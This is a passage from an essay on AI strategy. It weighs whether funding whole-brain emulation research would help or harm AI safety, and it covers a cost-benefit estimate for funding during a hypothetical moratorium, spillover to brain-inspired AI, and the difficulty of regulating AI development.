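Eth tries to avoid the spillover problem by choosing what to fund. He thinks emulation needs nanoscale probes. Brain-inspired AI could probably do without them, so better probes should hasten emulation more than they hasten brain-inspired AI.

Eth recognises that better probes could also lead brain-inspired AI to arrive before de novo AI, which he would regard as a change for the worse. He answers that if emulation and brain-inspired AI would arrive close together, as he expects, a modest shift is more likely to change their order than to move either ahead of de novo AI. Suppose, for illustration, that de novo AI would arrive in 2040, brain-inspired AI in 2050 and emulation in 2052. If better probes bring emulation forward by six years and brain-inspired AI by three, emulation arrives in 2046, a year before brain-inspired AI, but de novo AI still arrives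 before both.

Eth's argument is sound if the probes speed up emulation more than brain-inspired AI, but they might not. Recordings from inside living neurons could reveal the rules by which synapses change, and designers of brain-inspired AI could use those rules sooner than an emulation team could. Language-model agents are also far ahead of both brain-based routes, so better probes are less likely to determine which kind of human-level AI comes first. The argument would become relevant again if de novo AI stalled.

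### If human-level AI arrives before emulation

Djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before anyone could emulate a human without AI's help. In that case, no emulated researchers would be available to guide the first transition to de novo AI. They could matter only for a later step, such as the move from human-level AI to superintelligence.

The memo describes three possible uses for emulations in that period. Companies or governments could copy trusted people, but AI and biological workers would both be far cheaper. Researchers could gradually enhance one emulated person until she became a superintelligence, but everyone else would have to stop improving de novo AI in the meantime. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values. Djbinder doubts that this would add much, since language models have already learned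 a great deal about human values from text, and researchers can interview living people, whereas scanning a brain to emulate it would destroy it.

This leaves a scenario in which governments recognise the danger, agree to a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI and keep it in place until emulations are ready. Djbinder uses it to estimate what $100 million of early funding would buy:

1. **Time saved:** If human-level AI is five years away, other funders might spend $250 million on emulation before then, and all the work together might save one month afterwards. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total, so it gets credit for 0.3 months, or about nine days.
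2. **Chance that the time matters:** Nine days help only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready. If it has a chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build and the funding saves Δ months, this probability is roughly hΔe^(−hT). For T = 12, it is highest when h is 1/12, and equals 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Djbinder uses 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.
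3. **Chance of the scenario:** The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that international politics would allow a moratorium. Together these make 1%.
4. **Benefit:** In that scenario, having emulations in time lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

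Multiplying these gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 per billion dollars. Smaller grants do better, because the first dollars save the most time:

| Extra funding | Time saved | Risk reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 basis points |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.3 basis points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 basis points |

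Djbinder concludes that $100 million is probably not worth spending, though $10 million might be. Every input is a guess, and the result is proportional to each one. Raising both 10% figures to 30% would increase the result from 0.3 to 2.7 basis points per billion dollars.

The estimate also leaves out spillover, which the memo calculates separately. On average, spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, which is much less alarming than the forum post suggests. But that day is an average over all the possible futures djbinder considers, while the nine days help in only 1% of them, so even a small acceleration could cancel the small benefit.

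### The case for funding some of the work anyway

Some of this research would be useful even if nobody ever ran an emulation, which is the best reason to fund it. The funding estimate counts only completed emulations that arrive during a moratorium, so it leaves out the value of learning how the brain's social drives work, which would help people align a brain-inspired AI. Byrnes thinks such projects should start early because they can't be rushed. He imagines a basic wiring map of a human brain in 2040 or 2050, followed by years of analysis, and expects the map to help whoever is working on alignment by then, even if they are much more intelligent than today's researchers.

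A commenter on the forum post separately argues that governments could fund emulation during a moratorium because they could verify its progress. People without special expertise could check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, whereas even specialists can't easily tell whether an alignment method will work on a much more capable AI. The post's author objects that emulation research is a form of AI research. If it uncovered the brain's learning algorithm, people outside the programme could use the algorithm to break the moratorium.

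This makes it hard to choose what to fund. Djbinder thinks the rules by which neurons change over hours and days are the most valuable target for early investment in emulation, but also the least likely to produce results in time. Discovering those rules would also help a brain-inspired project more than any other discovery. Work on the innate drives is safer to fund, because an AI developer can build a capable system without them. A modest programme that mapped the steering subsystem but didn't study the learning rules would make an early emulation much less likely, but its risk of spillover would be much lower.

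### Slowing self-improvement

The question of what to reach first also applies to AI systems that help build their successors. People may be able to hold AI at one level of ability until they know how to align the next, though they can't choose to reach a safe human mind first. During that pause, existing models could do some of what Salamon hoped emulations would do. These models run in many copies and have already found ways to reduce known faults in small models. Unlike emulations, they don't have a known person's values, so people would have to check their work more carefully.

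By the earlier inequality, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the next step by more than it adds in other risks. But some people alive today might die before advanced technology could save them. *Superintelligence 27* notes that anyone who gives special weight to existing people has a reason to prefer speed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal limit on how fast companies develop AI in this way. Eth argued in 2017 that trying to slow a risky technology is usually a worse use of effort than accelerating its safeguards. Eth's reasons were that powerful interests would resist, that the campaign could lead researchers to dismiss every safety concern as alarmism, and that the least cautious developers would take the lead if only cautious ones slowed down. A law that applied to every developer would prevent the last problem, but only in countries that enforced it.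 Eth also thought one more researcher would make a larger difference working on safeguards, because few people work on them compared with the number advancing AI.

Enforcement would be easier against some routes than others. Training a leading language model takes a huge number of chips, which governments can count. Someone looking for the brain's learning algorithm might need only small experiments and a place to publish them. In the comments on the forum post, Byrnes says governments are extremely unlikely to regulate such work. He points out that US export controls on an algorithm once failed to stop it spreading and were then struck down as unconstitutional. The post's author thinks a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could still delay this research considerably, though not indefinitely.

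Byrnes also warns that researchers developing alternatives to language models often sincerely believe that their work makes AI safer, and could win support from people who want to pause language model development. A limit only on large training runs could therefore move talent and money towards brain-inspired AI. Alignment researchers would then have more time to work on language models, but brain-inspired AI would arrive sooner, and much of their work might not apply to it.
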